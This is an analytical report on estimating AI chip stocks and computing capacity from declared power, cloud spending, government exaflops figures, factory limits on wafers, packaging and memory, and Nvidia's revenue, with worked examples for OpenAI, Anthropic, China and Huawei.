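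3. *Allow for errors in OpenAI's own total.* This factor ranges from 0.90 to 1.20, with a median of 1.04. The IT power comes to about 1,950 MW, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.
4. *Divide the power among chip models.* OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts of several years. Epoch AI therefore assumes that each year's additions had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, after a delay for installation of half a quarter to two quarters.
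5. *Divide by the power per chip.* An H100 server draws 1,275 watts for each chip in it. An overhead factor of 1.14 (1.00 to 1.35) covers the other computing equipment in the building and raises this to 1,453 watts.
6. *Convert to H100e and add up.* The median is 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The table below is a simplified version with the same total. The GB200 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100's Hopper. The ratio of Hopper to Blackwell chips comes from Epoch AI's model, and the A100 row is the amount needed to reach the total.

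| Chip | Power (MW) | Watts per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 170 | 926 | 184,000 | 58,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 902 | 1,453 | 621,000 | 621,000 |
| GB200 | 878 | 2,090 | 420,000 | 1,063,000 |
| Total | 1,950 | | 1,225,000 | 1,742,000 |

The GB200s use less than half of the power but supply about 60% of the computing capacity, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed mix of chips. The same 1,950 MW would support 1.34 million H100e if every chip were an H100 and 2.36 million if every chip were a GB200. The computing capacity per gigawatt also changes from year to year. OpenAI's declared power grew 3.2-fold in 2025, while its estimated computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold, from 384,000 H100e.

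The choice between IT power and gross power is the weakest step in the conversion. Epoch AI favours IT power partly because gross power would give a surprisingly low result of just over 1 million H100e. That reasoning is acceptable for getting the best estimate of OpenAI's capacity, but it would be circular in a check on OpenAI's honesty, because the analyst would be choosing the interpretation that makes the declaration look right.

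SpaceX has declared both power and chip counts, so its figures allow a rough test. By April 2026, the two Colossus sites had 200,000 Hopper chips, 140,000 GB200s or similar Blackwells, and 110,000 of the newer GB300s. At Epoch AI's wattages, these would draw about 830 MW of IT power, against the declared 1.0 GW. The difference is consistent with SpaceX declaring gross power, although rounding and a higher overhead factor could also explain it. An analyst who knew the mix of chips but treated the 1.0 GW as IT power would have overestimated SpaceX's capacity by about a fifth.

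### Deployment lag

The delay between a chip's sale and its first use has only a small effect on the OpenAI estimate. OpenAI declared capacity it was already using, so the delay changes the likely mix of chips but not how much power they drew. Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, and a longer delay means fewer of them were running by the end of 2025.

Deployment lag has a much larger effect when the estimate begins with chips sold. Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e, or 69%, were running at the end of 2025. The 90% interval is 2.6 to 4.6 million, and uncertainty about the lag is a major reason it is so wide.

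Chips can be held up during server assembly or installation in the data centre, and there is little evidence about how long the delay usually is. In early 2025, many buyers of GB200s reportedly had the servers for months before they could run them, because the racks overheated. Strong sales are some evidence against a large backlog, since customers would eventually stop buying chips they couldn't install. But that evidence arrives late, and customers may keep buying for a while to secure their place in the queue.

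An average delay can also mislead when some chips wait much longer than others. Suppose a third of all chips start work immediately, the rest wait a year, and the total stock triples every year. Then 56% of the stock is running at any time. An analyst who assumed that every chip waits a year would estimate 33%.

### Checking power against spending

The amount that a developer pays for rented chips gives a second estimate:

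> H100e = annual rate of spending at the end of the year ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI fits a growth curve to the two totals and estimates that spending was running at $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 per hour, one H100e costs about $17,100 a year, so Anthropic had around 209,000 H100e at that point, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

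For OpenAI, the same method starts from reported spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025.

| Date | H100e from power (90% interval) | H100e from spending (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The close match for 2025 is partly luck, because both intervals are wide. For 2024, the spending estimate is 32% higher than the power estimate. Annual totals do not show how fast OpenAI was spending on 31 December, and if its bills rose sharply only after the new year, the growth curve gives too high a rate for the end of 2024. The power figure for that year is also coarser, since 0.6 GW could be rounded from anything between 0.55 and 0.65 GW. The two estimates are still compatible, but a difference of this size could hide more than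 100,000 H100e.

Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its power directly, while the spending estimate needs more assumptions. An auditor might prefer the spending estimate, because every dollar OpenAI paid to rent chips is also revenue for a cloud company, and an auditor with access to both sets of accounts could compare them.

Both methods also depend on which computing capacity a declaration includes. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on capacity that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's. OpenAI did not pay for this capacity, and Epoch AI thinks the declared gigawatts probably exclude it. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the chips that cloud companies use to run its models for their customers. Two developers with identical operations could therefore honestly declare quite different amounts.

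### Anthropic's power and spending disagree

Anthropic's power figure for 2025 comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, sent to its investors. According to the memo, Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of the year, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI had an incentive to exaggerate its lead, so if the memo is biased, 1.4 GW is probably too low.

Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the rest ran Nvidia chips and Google TPUs, which provide 977. This gives 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising the Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

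By this estimate, Anthropic had 68% as much computing capacity as OpenAI, but it spent only 42% as much on cloud services. If capacity were proportional to spending, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e. That seems too low, because two Amazon sites in Indiana and Mississippi probably supplied it with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips, and it also rented large numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs.

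Epoch AI suggests several explanations. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and a data centre that opens in October counts in full towards year-end power but adds only three months of rent. Anthropic may also have paid less per unit of computing, because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's. Trainium2 also needs more power for the same computing capacity, which is part of why the ratio falls from about 75% in power to 68% in H100e. The power and spending figures may also be based on different accounting.

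Faster growth alone doesn't seem to be enough to bring the ratio to 68%. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic's capacity grew 5.7-fold in 2025 and OpenAI's 4.5-fold. If both had grown steadily and paid constant prices, the difference in growth would raise the ratio implied by spending from 42% to about 46%. To reach 68%, Anthropic would also have had to pay about a third less per H100e-hour. A discount of that size is believable. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimates that Google's newest TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed, although that is Google's cost, not the price Anthropic paid.

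### Exaflops declared by governments

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regularly announces the country's AI computing capacity, which it calls "intelligent computing" capacity. On 20 October, a ministry official said it was 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year (Zhou and Zhao, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*). One exaflops is 10^18 operations per second. The ministry's five-year plan for the sector, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), gives 1,590 exaflops for 2025 and sets a target of 9,800 for 2030.

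The plan does not specify how many bits each number in these operations has, so the chip count is uncertain by a factor of two. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers.

| Chinese figure | Exaflops | H100s if 16-bit | H100s if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |
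| Target for 2030 | 9,800 | 9.9 million | 5.0 million |

The 16-bit column is very probably the right one. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, labelled the ministry's figure of 2,185 exaflops for the end of June 2026 as FP16, the usual name for a 16-bit format. The 16-bit reading for 2025 is also fairly close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts in China.

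The ministry's older figures seem to follow a different convention. According to an article from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the ministry put intelligent computing at only 90 exaflops at the end of 2024. But the growth rate in the June 2026 announcement implies about 790 exaflops in June 2025, nearly nine times as much six months later. China can't have installed chips that fast. The ministry probably switched from counting 32-bit arithmetic to counting 16-bit arithmetic, which AI chips do many times faster. An earlier government plan, translated into English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, implied a target of about 105 exaflops of intelligent computing for 2025. Comparing that with the 1,590 later reported would suggest that China had reached 15 times its target.

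The totals depend at least partly on what data-centre operators report. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, in its notice for the ministry's 2024 survey (*上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025), told operators to register every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each. A centre of that size could power about 170 H100s, so the threshold is low enough to cover most serious AI facilities. The ministry has since been building an automated national monitoring system on the same platform.

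The year-end survey may explain why China's reported computing capacity jumped in late 2025. The reported growth rates imply about 1,050 exaflops in September 2025, so China would have added some 540 in the last three months of that year, compared with about 600 in the whole first half of 2026. Operators may have installed that many chips at the end of 2025, or the annual survey may have counted centres missing from the quarterly figures, much as China's economic census revealed unrecorded coal use. If the survey did add missing centres, an analyst who treated the whole increase as new chips would look for imports or production in the wrong quarter.

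Reaching the 2030 target of 9,800 exaflops from 1,590 would take growth of 44% a year. At the latest reported rate, which is faster, China would get there in early 2028. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) quotes a similar forecast, nearly 10,000 exaflops, from an official at a government-linked research centre. He expects 85% of that capacity to be used for inference, or running trained models.

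Britain counts exaflops differently from China. The government-funded supercomputer Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, whose processors match the H100 in peak speed, and an advertised AI performance of 21 exaflops. That is nearly 4,000 trillion operations per second for each chip, about four times the H100's ordinary 16-bit speed. The British figure uses 8-bit numbers and then doubles the result, because Nvidia's chips can skip some multiplications by zero. At 16-bit speed, Isambard-AI would have about 5.4 exaflops, so comparing Britain's advertised exaflops directly with China's would overstate Britain's relative computing capacity about fourfold.

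### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

Converting everything to H100e removes most of these problems, but it understates the capacity of chips such as Nvidia's H20, which run models better than their arithmetic speed suggests. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100e. It considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving users. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that purpose, the total would be almost seven times as large.

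A chip count can't be converted to computing power without knowing the chip models. Xinhua, for example, reports that China has 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each. Ten thousand H20s equal 1,500 H100 equivalents (H100e), while ten thousand GB200s equal 25,300.

Epoch AI introduced a separate measure for inference in November 2026. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by memory and the links between chips as well as by arithmetic speed. The choice of measure affects growth rates as well as totals. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the new index to chip sales and found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A developer whose chips followed the same trend could truthfully declare either number. If it declared the larger one, an analyst working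 in H100e would think it had overstated its growth by more than three quarters.

Analysts can avoid the problem by keeping a separate balance for each chip model, but only if the declaration lists chips by model. OpenAI's figures in gigawatts and China's in exaflops don't list them that way.

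## Factory capacity as a ceiling: wafers, packaging and memory

After converting a declaration into a number of chips, an analyst next checks whether factories could have made that many. Each finished chip needs processor dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and time on a packaging line. Extra wafers can't make up for a shortage of memory, so the scarcest input limits how many chips the industry can finish.

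### From inputs to finished chips

Epoch AI uses three formulas to work out how much of each input a given number of chips requires:

> Logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)
>
> Packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)
>
> Memory spending = (chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte) ÷ packaging yield

Yield is the share of parts that work. Epoch AI estimates die yields of 50% to 85% at advanced factories, with larger dies at the lower end, and packaging yields of 95% to 99% for the mature version of CoWoS. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package usually ruins the die and memory inside it. The memory formula is in dollars because the available estimates of the total HBM market are in dollars.

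Take 100,000 of Nvidia's H200s, which combine the H100's processor with 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

1. *Logic wafers.* The die measures 814 square millimetres, so about 60 fit on a wafer. With a die yield of 65% and a packaging yield of 97%, each wafer ends up as about 38 finished chips, and 100,000 chips take about 2,640 wafers.
2. *Packaging wafers.* A die with three memory stacks on either side covers roughly 50 by 35 millimetres. About 29 of these fit on a wafer and 28 survive packaging, so the chips need about 3,550 packaging wafers.
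3. *Memory.* At $15 per GB, the memory in each chip costs $2,115. Allowing for failed packages raises this to $2,180, or $218 million for all 100,000.

At Epoch AI's wafer prices, these inputs cost about $3,070 per chip, and minor parts add a few hundred dollars. Epoch AI's figure for the H200 is $3,480, so the yields and prices in the example are probably close to those Epoch AI uses.

Running the formulas in reverse gives a ceiling on chip production. For each input, the table shows how many H200s the world could have made in 2025 if the entire supply had gone into them.

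| Input | Needed for 100,000 H200s | World supply in 2025 | H200s this could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (5-nanometre class) | 2,640 | 2.4 million | 91 million |
| Packaging wafers | 3,550 | 645,000 | 18 million |
| HBM | $218 million | $35 billion | 16 million |

Memory sets the lowest limit, at 16 million chips. The limit set by logic wafers is nearly six times higher because most advanced wafers become processors for phones and computers.

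A ceiling on computing capacity also depends on which chips the factories make. With the same assumptions about price and yield, $35 billion of memory would be enough for nearly 12 million of Nvidia's B200s. Each B200 has 192 GB of memory but is more than twice as fast as an H200, so the memory limit rises from 16 million to about 27 million H100e. To be sure that a declaration is impossible, an analyst has to assume the mix of chips that gets the most computing capacity out of the scarce input.

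### Estimating the world's supply

Epoch AI estimates logic wafer production from TSMC's accounts, which break down revenue by manufacturing process. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometre process. At $20,000 per wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI divides this by TSMC's assumed 90% share of world capacity to get 445,000 wafers worldwide. The revenue figure is reliable, but the wafer price is a guess within a range of $17,000 to $22,000, so TSMC's output that quarter could have been between 364,000 and 471,000 wafers.

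TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Industry analysts put it at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Epoch AI assumes capacity grew steadily between those dates and adds up the monthly figures, which gives about 645,000 wafers for 2025. If TSMC installed most of its new equipment in the autumn, the true total was lower.

Epoch AI estimates the size of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market by dividing one company's HBM revenue by its market share. For example, Micron earned nearly $2 billion from HBM in one quarter of 2025, so the market was worth about $10 billion that quarter if Micron's share was 20%, or about $11 billion if it was 18%. Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones because Micron has published estimates of the whole market ($18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025) and Goldman Sachs put 2025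 at $36 billion.

### Manufacturing lags and unsold chips

Factories use wafers, packaging capacity and memory weeks before the finished chip is sold. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale, and that the chip enters packaging, where it receives its memory, about 8 weeks before. It therefore assigns 77% of the logic in a quarter's sales, and two-thirds of the packaging and memory, to the previous quarter. Packaging capacity nearly doubled in 2025, so an analyst who compared sales with capacity on the same date would set the ceiling about 10% too high.

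Nvidia has also made chips that it hasn't yet sold. In January 2026 it held $21.4 billion of inventory, made up of $3.8 billion in raw materials, $8.8 billion in unfinished products and $8.8 billion in finished ones. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of this inventory to AI chips, in line with their share of Nvidia's revenue.

Companies record inventory at production cost, so Epoch AI divides the inventory's value by the production cost per chip to estimate the number of chips. It estimates a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so $1 billion of finished B200s would be about 156,000 chips. Dividing by a selling price of $35,000 would give only about 29,000.

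The unfinished products are harder to interpret, because some have used only a logic wafer while others have their memory attached. Epoch AI assumes that 70% have reached the packaging stage, with a range of 55% to 82%, based on how long a chip spends at each step. It also assumes that about half of the raw materials are HBM. Nvidia discloses neither figure. Nvidia's fiscal year also ended nearly four weeks after the calendar year, so some of the inputs that Epoch AI counts in 2025 were probably used in January.

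About 700,000 of the finished chips were H200s, according to a Reuters report. These chips used wafers and memory in 2025 but weren't running in any data centre.

### How tight the ceiling was in 2025

Epoch AI estimates in its full methodology that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 87% of CoWoS packaging capacity, 90% of HBM by value and 10% of advanced logic wafers in 2025. A shorter Epoch AI analysis gives over 90% for both packaging and memory and about 12% for logic. It assumes a 16-week lag for logic and compares the chips with supply from a slightly earlier period, when less of each input was available. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11% for logic. These differences are too small to change the conclusion about which inputs were scarce.

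Packaging and memory set a fairly tight ceiling on AI chip production. If the four companies used 90% of the world's HBM, total production of similar chips could have been at most 11% higher than theirs. The supply of logic wafers would have allowed ten times as many. AI companies could also get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, whereas more packaging or memory mostly required new production lines.

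Epoch AI calculates these percentages by starting from its own estimates of chips sold and working back to the inputs, so they can test whether the sales estimates are physically possible but are not an independent measure of chip production. If the four companies had appeared to use 120% of the world's memory, for example, there would have been an error somewhere. In Epoch AI's simulations for 2025, the chance that the companies' use exceeded supply was about 0% for packaging and 5% for memory.

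Passing this test doesn't rule out large errors for a single company. Amazon used only about 6% of the world's HBM, so Epoch AI's early 1.8-fold overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips would have raised the four companies' combined share from 90% to about 95%, which is still possible because it is below 100%.

The ceiling also loosens when factories expand faster than chip designers can use the new capacity. The four companies used 98% of packaging capacity at the end of 2024 and 99% in early 2025, when a claim of even 5% more chips would have looked impossible. TSMC then expanded, and by the end of 2025 the share had fallen to about 84%, so packaging alone would have allowed 19% more chips. But the companies' share of memory capacity had risen from 64% to 97% during the year, so an analyst who followed only packaging would have greatly overestimated how many more chips could be made.

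The unexplained remainder is still large in absolute terms. A tenth of the 2025 HBM supply would be enough for about 1.6 million H200s. Some of the remainder went to companies that Epoch AI doesn't track, such as Microsoft and Huawei, and some may have sat in warehouses or never existed. Epoch AI advises against treating the remainder as a precise measure of any of these.

A sudden change in the remainder can still be informative. In the last quarter of 2024, the four companies' use left about $2.65 billion of HBM unexplained, or 36% of the market. The unexplained amount fell to $940 million in the next quarter. Chinese companies had been stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in December alone, worth roughly $1.3 to $1.7 billion. An analyst unaware of the stockpile could have seen from the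 unexplained amounts that a large buyer was missing from the count, although Epoch AI calculated them after the shipments had been reported.

Logic may become a much tighter ceiling in later years. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that AI will use about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Packaging may become harder to track, because Amkor, an American packaging company whose capacity is unknown, has reportedly been packaging H200s under an agreement with TSMC. A ceiling based only on TSMC's own packaging lines would be too low.

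### How independent the cross-checks are

Epoch AI's counts of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's published counts in every quarter of 2025. Epoch AI suggests that the fixed wafer price it uses may be too low, which would make its counts too high. The two sets of counts agree well, but 3-nanometre wafers are the least important input here, because Nvidia made its 2025 chips on the 5-nanometre family of processes and most 3-nanometre wafers went to companies such as Apple.

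The checks on packaging and memory are more relevant. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated 187,000. For Google in 2025, JP Morgan's figure was 96,000 and Epoch AI's was 81,000, possibly because JP Morgan included Broadcom's other customers. TrendForce's estimates of the four companies' shares of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) add up to 95%, which would leave 5% for everyone else, rather than the 10% implied by Epoch AI's estimates.

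This agreement is hard to weigh as evidence because the banks and research firms don't publish their methods and may rely on the same industry contacts. Some of the capacity figures in Epoch AI's model come from SemiWiki, an industry website, and Epoch AI also cites SemiWiki's estimates of AMD's and Google's shares as a check on the results.

Nvidia's accounts provide a better test. In April 2025, the US government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20, and the company wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. Epoch AI divided this by its estimate of the chip's production cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Separate reports of the number of stranded H20s gave the same range.

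The write-down comes from a securities filing and the chip count from outside reports, so the two figures look independent. They would be less so if the people behind those reports had got their count by dividing the write-down by a cost per chip. The range is also wide enough that a 15% error in the cost estimate would go unnoticed. The match supports Epoch AI's production cost estimates, which Epoch needs to convert inventory to chips, but it doesn't test Epoch's estimates of factory capacity.

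### China's own production

The method is much harder to apply to China, because Huawei doesn't publish its chip output and American export controls have given it strong reasons to hide where its parts come from. Estimates of how many Ascend chips it made in 2025 differ by a factor of four:

| Source | Ascend chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | about 300,000 of the 910C model alone |
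| US Commerce Department | 200,000 |

Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 chips, equal to 530,000 H100e. It suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. But Epoch AI relies mainly on SemiAnalysis for the 910C, so the agreement between the two isn't independent evidence. ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese designers together had supplied about 904,000 H100e, but it takes its Huawei figures from Epoch AI. Much of the public information about Chinese production therefore depends on SemiAnalysis.

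Cambricon's annual report makes its output easier to estimate. According to Epoch AI, about 110,000 of the chips it sold in 2025 were for data centres. At 0.26 H100e each, those chips total only about 29,000 H100e.

#### Dies from TSMC

An analyst who capped Huawei's 2024 and 2025 output using the capacity of SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes its processors, would have set the cap far too low. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo.

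The 910B has one die and the 910C has two, so SemiAnalysis's production figures for the two years imply about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. TSMC's dies alone could have been enough for all the chips. A count of China's domestic production would have missed TSMC's wafers, but a world total would have included them, since TSMC made them and was paid for them.

SMIC's yields are another obstacle. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer, the share of good dies falls exponentially as the dies get bigger. Epoch AI gives the example of a process on which 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, but only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei cut die size from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the newer Ascend 950, which on those assumptions would double the yield from 18% to 35%. An outsider who knew exactly how many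 wafers SMIC processed could still be wrong by a factor of two about the number of working chips.

SMIC is also slow to produce chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that it takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Wafers that SMIC starts in the summer may not become chips until the following year.

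#### The memory stockpile

Patel and colleagues argue that memory, not SMIC, limits Huawei's production. They estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, mostly from Samsung. Epoch AI uses this figure to work out how many more 910Cs Huawei could make in 2026:

1. At 16 GB each, 13 million stacks hold 208 million GB. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, or 166 million GB.
2. Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs in late 2024 and 2025, with 64 GB each. If only 80% of packages worked, these used 24 million GB.
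3. It also made about 610,000 910Cs, with 128 GB each, which used 98 million GB.
4. That leaves about 45 million GB, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

The result depends heavily on Huawei's assumed share of the stockpile. The remaining memory would be enough for only 150,000 chips if the share was 70%, but 410,000 if it was 90%. Estimates of fuel inventories have the same problem in countries that export most of what they produce.

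Because of the stockpile, an analyst also needs a separate balance for memory, one that counts the stock held at the start of the year as well as what was made or imported during it. Even then, the memory supply doesn't settle the disagreement about 2025. Making 805,000 Ascends would have taken about 7 million stacks, well within the 13 million, and making 200,000 would have taken fewer.

#### A forecast that missed

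In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 because its foreign memory would run out. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends (880,000 H100e), and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number of chips.

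| Chips in 2026 | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not standard HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The forecast for Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips. The forecast total was wrong mainly because Huawei designed a chip that works with slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for leading models. The supply of a component limits chip production only while designers keep using that component, and a severe shortage gives them a good reason to stop.

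Even the 240,000 is uncertain. Epoch AI treats the forecasts of CXMT's capacity as year-end figures and allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend. Without these two assumptions, its estimate would be four times higher. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. If that is right, much of the memory in the 950DT may have come from somewhere else.

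Price increases suggest that memory was still scarce. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, and that Cambricon and smaller rivals had also raised prices. These increases are consistent with a production limit, but they don't show how many chips that limit allows.

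### Testing whether exports to China reduce American supply

The US government now has a practical reason to ask how scarce these inputs are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets American companies apply to sell chips up to the H200's level to China. The bureau, which runs export controls, requires applicants to certify, with supporting data, that the sales won't delay any US customers' orders. Applicants must also show that the exports won't take up foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or more advanced chips for American users. The total computing power of a chip's exports can't exceed half that of the same chip's shipments for use in the United States.

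The rule doesn't explain how to test any of this, so IFP proposed a method. Making chips for China reduces American supply if three conditions hold:

1. The Chinese and American orders need at least one of the same inputs.
2. That input is scarce.
3. American customers would otherwise have received the chips made from it.

IFP concluded that new H200 production in 2026 very probably met all three conditions. The H200 and the B200 use the same type of memory stack, six in an H200 and eight in a B200, so each H200 takes up three quarters of the memory a B200 needs. The B200 is also much faster, so by IFP's calculation the United States would lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. In early March 2026, after making about 250,000 H200s for China, Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity to its newest chips for American customers, which supports the idea of a trade-off.

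The figure of three quarters is a maximum, because it assumes that memory makers couldn't produce any more. IFP's evidence of scarcity also comes largely from executives at Nvidia, TSMC and the memory companies, who have a commercial interest in saying demand is overwhelming. Epoch AI's estimates for late 2025 support their claims more strongly for memory (97% used) than for packaging (84% used).

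IFP found only weak evidence that exporting H200s Nvidia had already made would hurt American buyers. Sales of the H100 and H200 outside China had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025. However, Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per chip, less than the American online price of $30,000 to $34,000, and some American customers might have bought the chips at the lower price.

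Applicants must tell the bureau how many of the chips they have shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States, a number that outsiders have had to estimate. The bureau can check the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate". An exporter can't know what TSMC would do with the capacity if the order were cancelled, so IFP recommends asking TSMC how full its packaging lines are and which other customers are waiting.

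## Vendor revenue: from dollars to chips to owners

Factory capacity limits how many AI chips could exist. Vendors' accounts are a closer guide to the number of chips customers received, but they are in dollars, so an analyst has to work out which products earned the money and what each one sold for. Nvidia's accounts matter most because it supplies most of the world's AI computing capacity.

### One quarter of Nvidia's sales

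Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales with roughly this calculation, which it repeats for each chip model:

> Chips sold = data centre revenue × computing share × hardware share × model's share ÷ average price

Here it is for August to October 2025, a quarter for which Nvidia gave unusually full details.

1. *Start with data centre revenue.* Nvidia (2025) reported $51.2 billion. This excludes gaming and self-driving cars.
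2. *Remove networking.* Nvidia also sells the switches and cables that connect chips. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* gives $8.19 billion for these and $43.03 billion for computing.
3. *Remove software and cloud services.* Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of computing revenue. At 97%, that is $41.74 billion.
4. *Split the rest by model.* The older Hopper chips brought in about $2 billion, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. H20 sales were only about $50 million, too little to need a separate row. The other $39.74 billion was Blackwell, and the B300, an upgraded B200 with more memory, accounted for two-thirds of that.
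5. *Divide by average price.* Epoch AI's ranges are $22,000 to $30,000 for a Hopper, $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for a B300. The table uses the middle of each range.
6. *Convert to H100e.* Both Blackwells count as about 2.53, because the B300 is no faster than the B200 on 8-bit numbers.

| Chip | Revenue ($ billion) | Average price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2.00 | $25,600 | 78,000 | 78,000 |
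| B200 | 13.25 | $37,230 | 356,000 | 901,000 |
| B300 | 26.49 | $43,150 | 614,000 | 1,553,000 |
| Total | 41.74 | | 1,048,000 | 2,532,000 |

Price is the weakest input, because Nvidia doesn't publish what customers pay. Most Blackwell chips go into racks of 72. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a B200 rack at $3.2 to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC's estimate works out to $36,000 per chip. Part of the rack price covers networking, which step 2 already subtracted, and part may go to other companies for components Nvidia doesn't make. Epoch AI therefore settled on a lower price range, and calls its final widening of that range "somewhat unprincipled".

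Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the number of chips from these ranges. The simulation picks a value for each uncertain input, calculates the chip count, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results form the 90% interval.

In this example, the estimate is 1.21 million chips if every price and the hardware share are set to the end of their range that gives the most chips, and 0.90 million if they are all set to the other end. These extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, since a price that is too high for one chip will often offset one that is too low for another. Treating each price range as an independent 90% interval gives roughly 0.96 to 1.14 million chips. But the same doubt about server parts affects both Blackwell prices, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction. If all the price errors move together, the interval widens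 to about 0.91 to 1.18 million.

The split of revenue between the two Blackwell chips hardly matters. If the B300 had earned half of the Blackwell revenue instead of two-thirds, the total would rise by only 2%. Dividing revenue wrongly between Hopper and Blackwell would matter more, because a dollar spent on Blackwell bought about 1.6 times as much computing capacity as a dollar spent on Hopper.

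### Nvidia's own totals

Nvidia has given outsiders one good chance to test this method. In late 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. He counted the two processor dies in each Blackwell package separately, so 6 million Blackwells means 3 million chips.

| Shipped through October 2025, excluding China | Nvidia | Epoch AI's model |
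|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4 million | 4.3 million |
| Blackwell chips | 3 million | 2.54 million |
| All chips | 7 million | 6.84 million |
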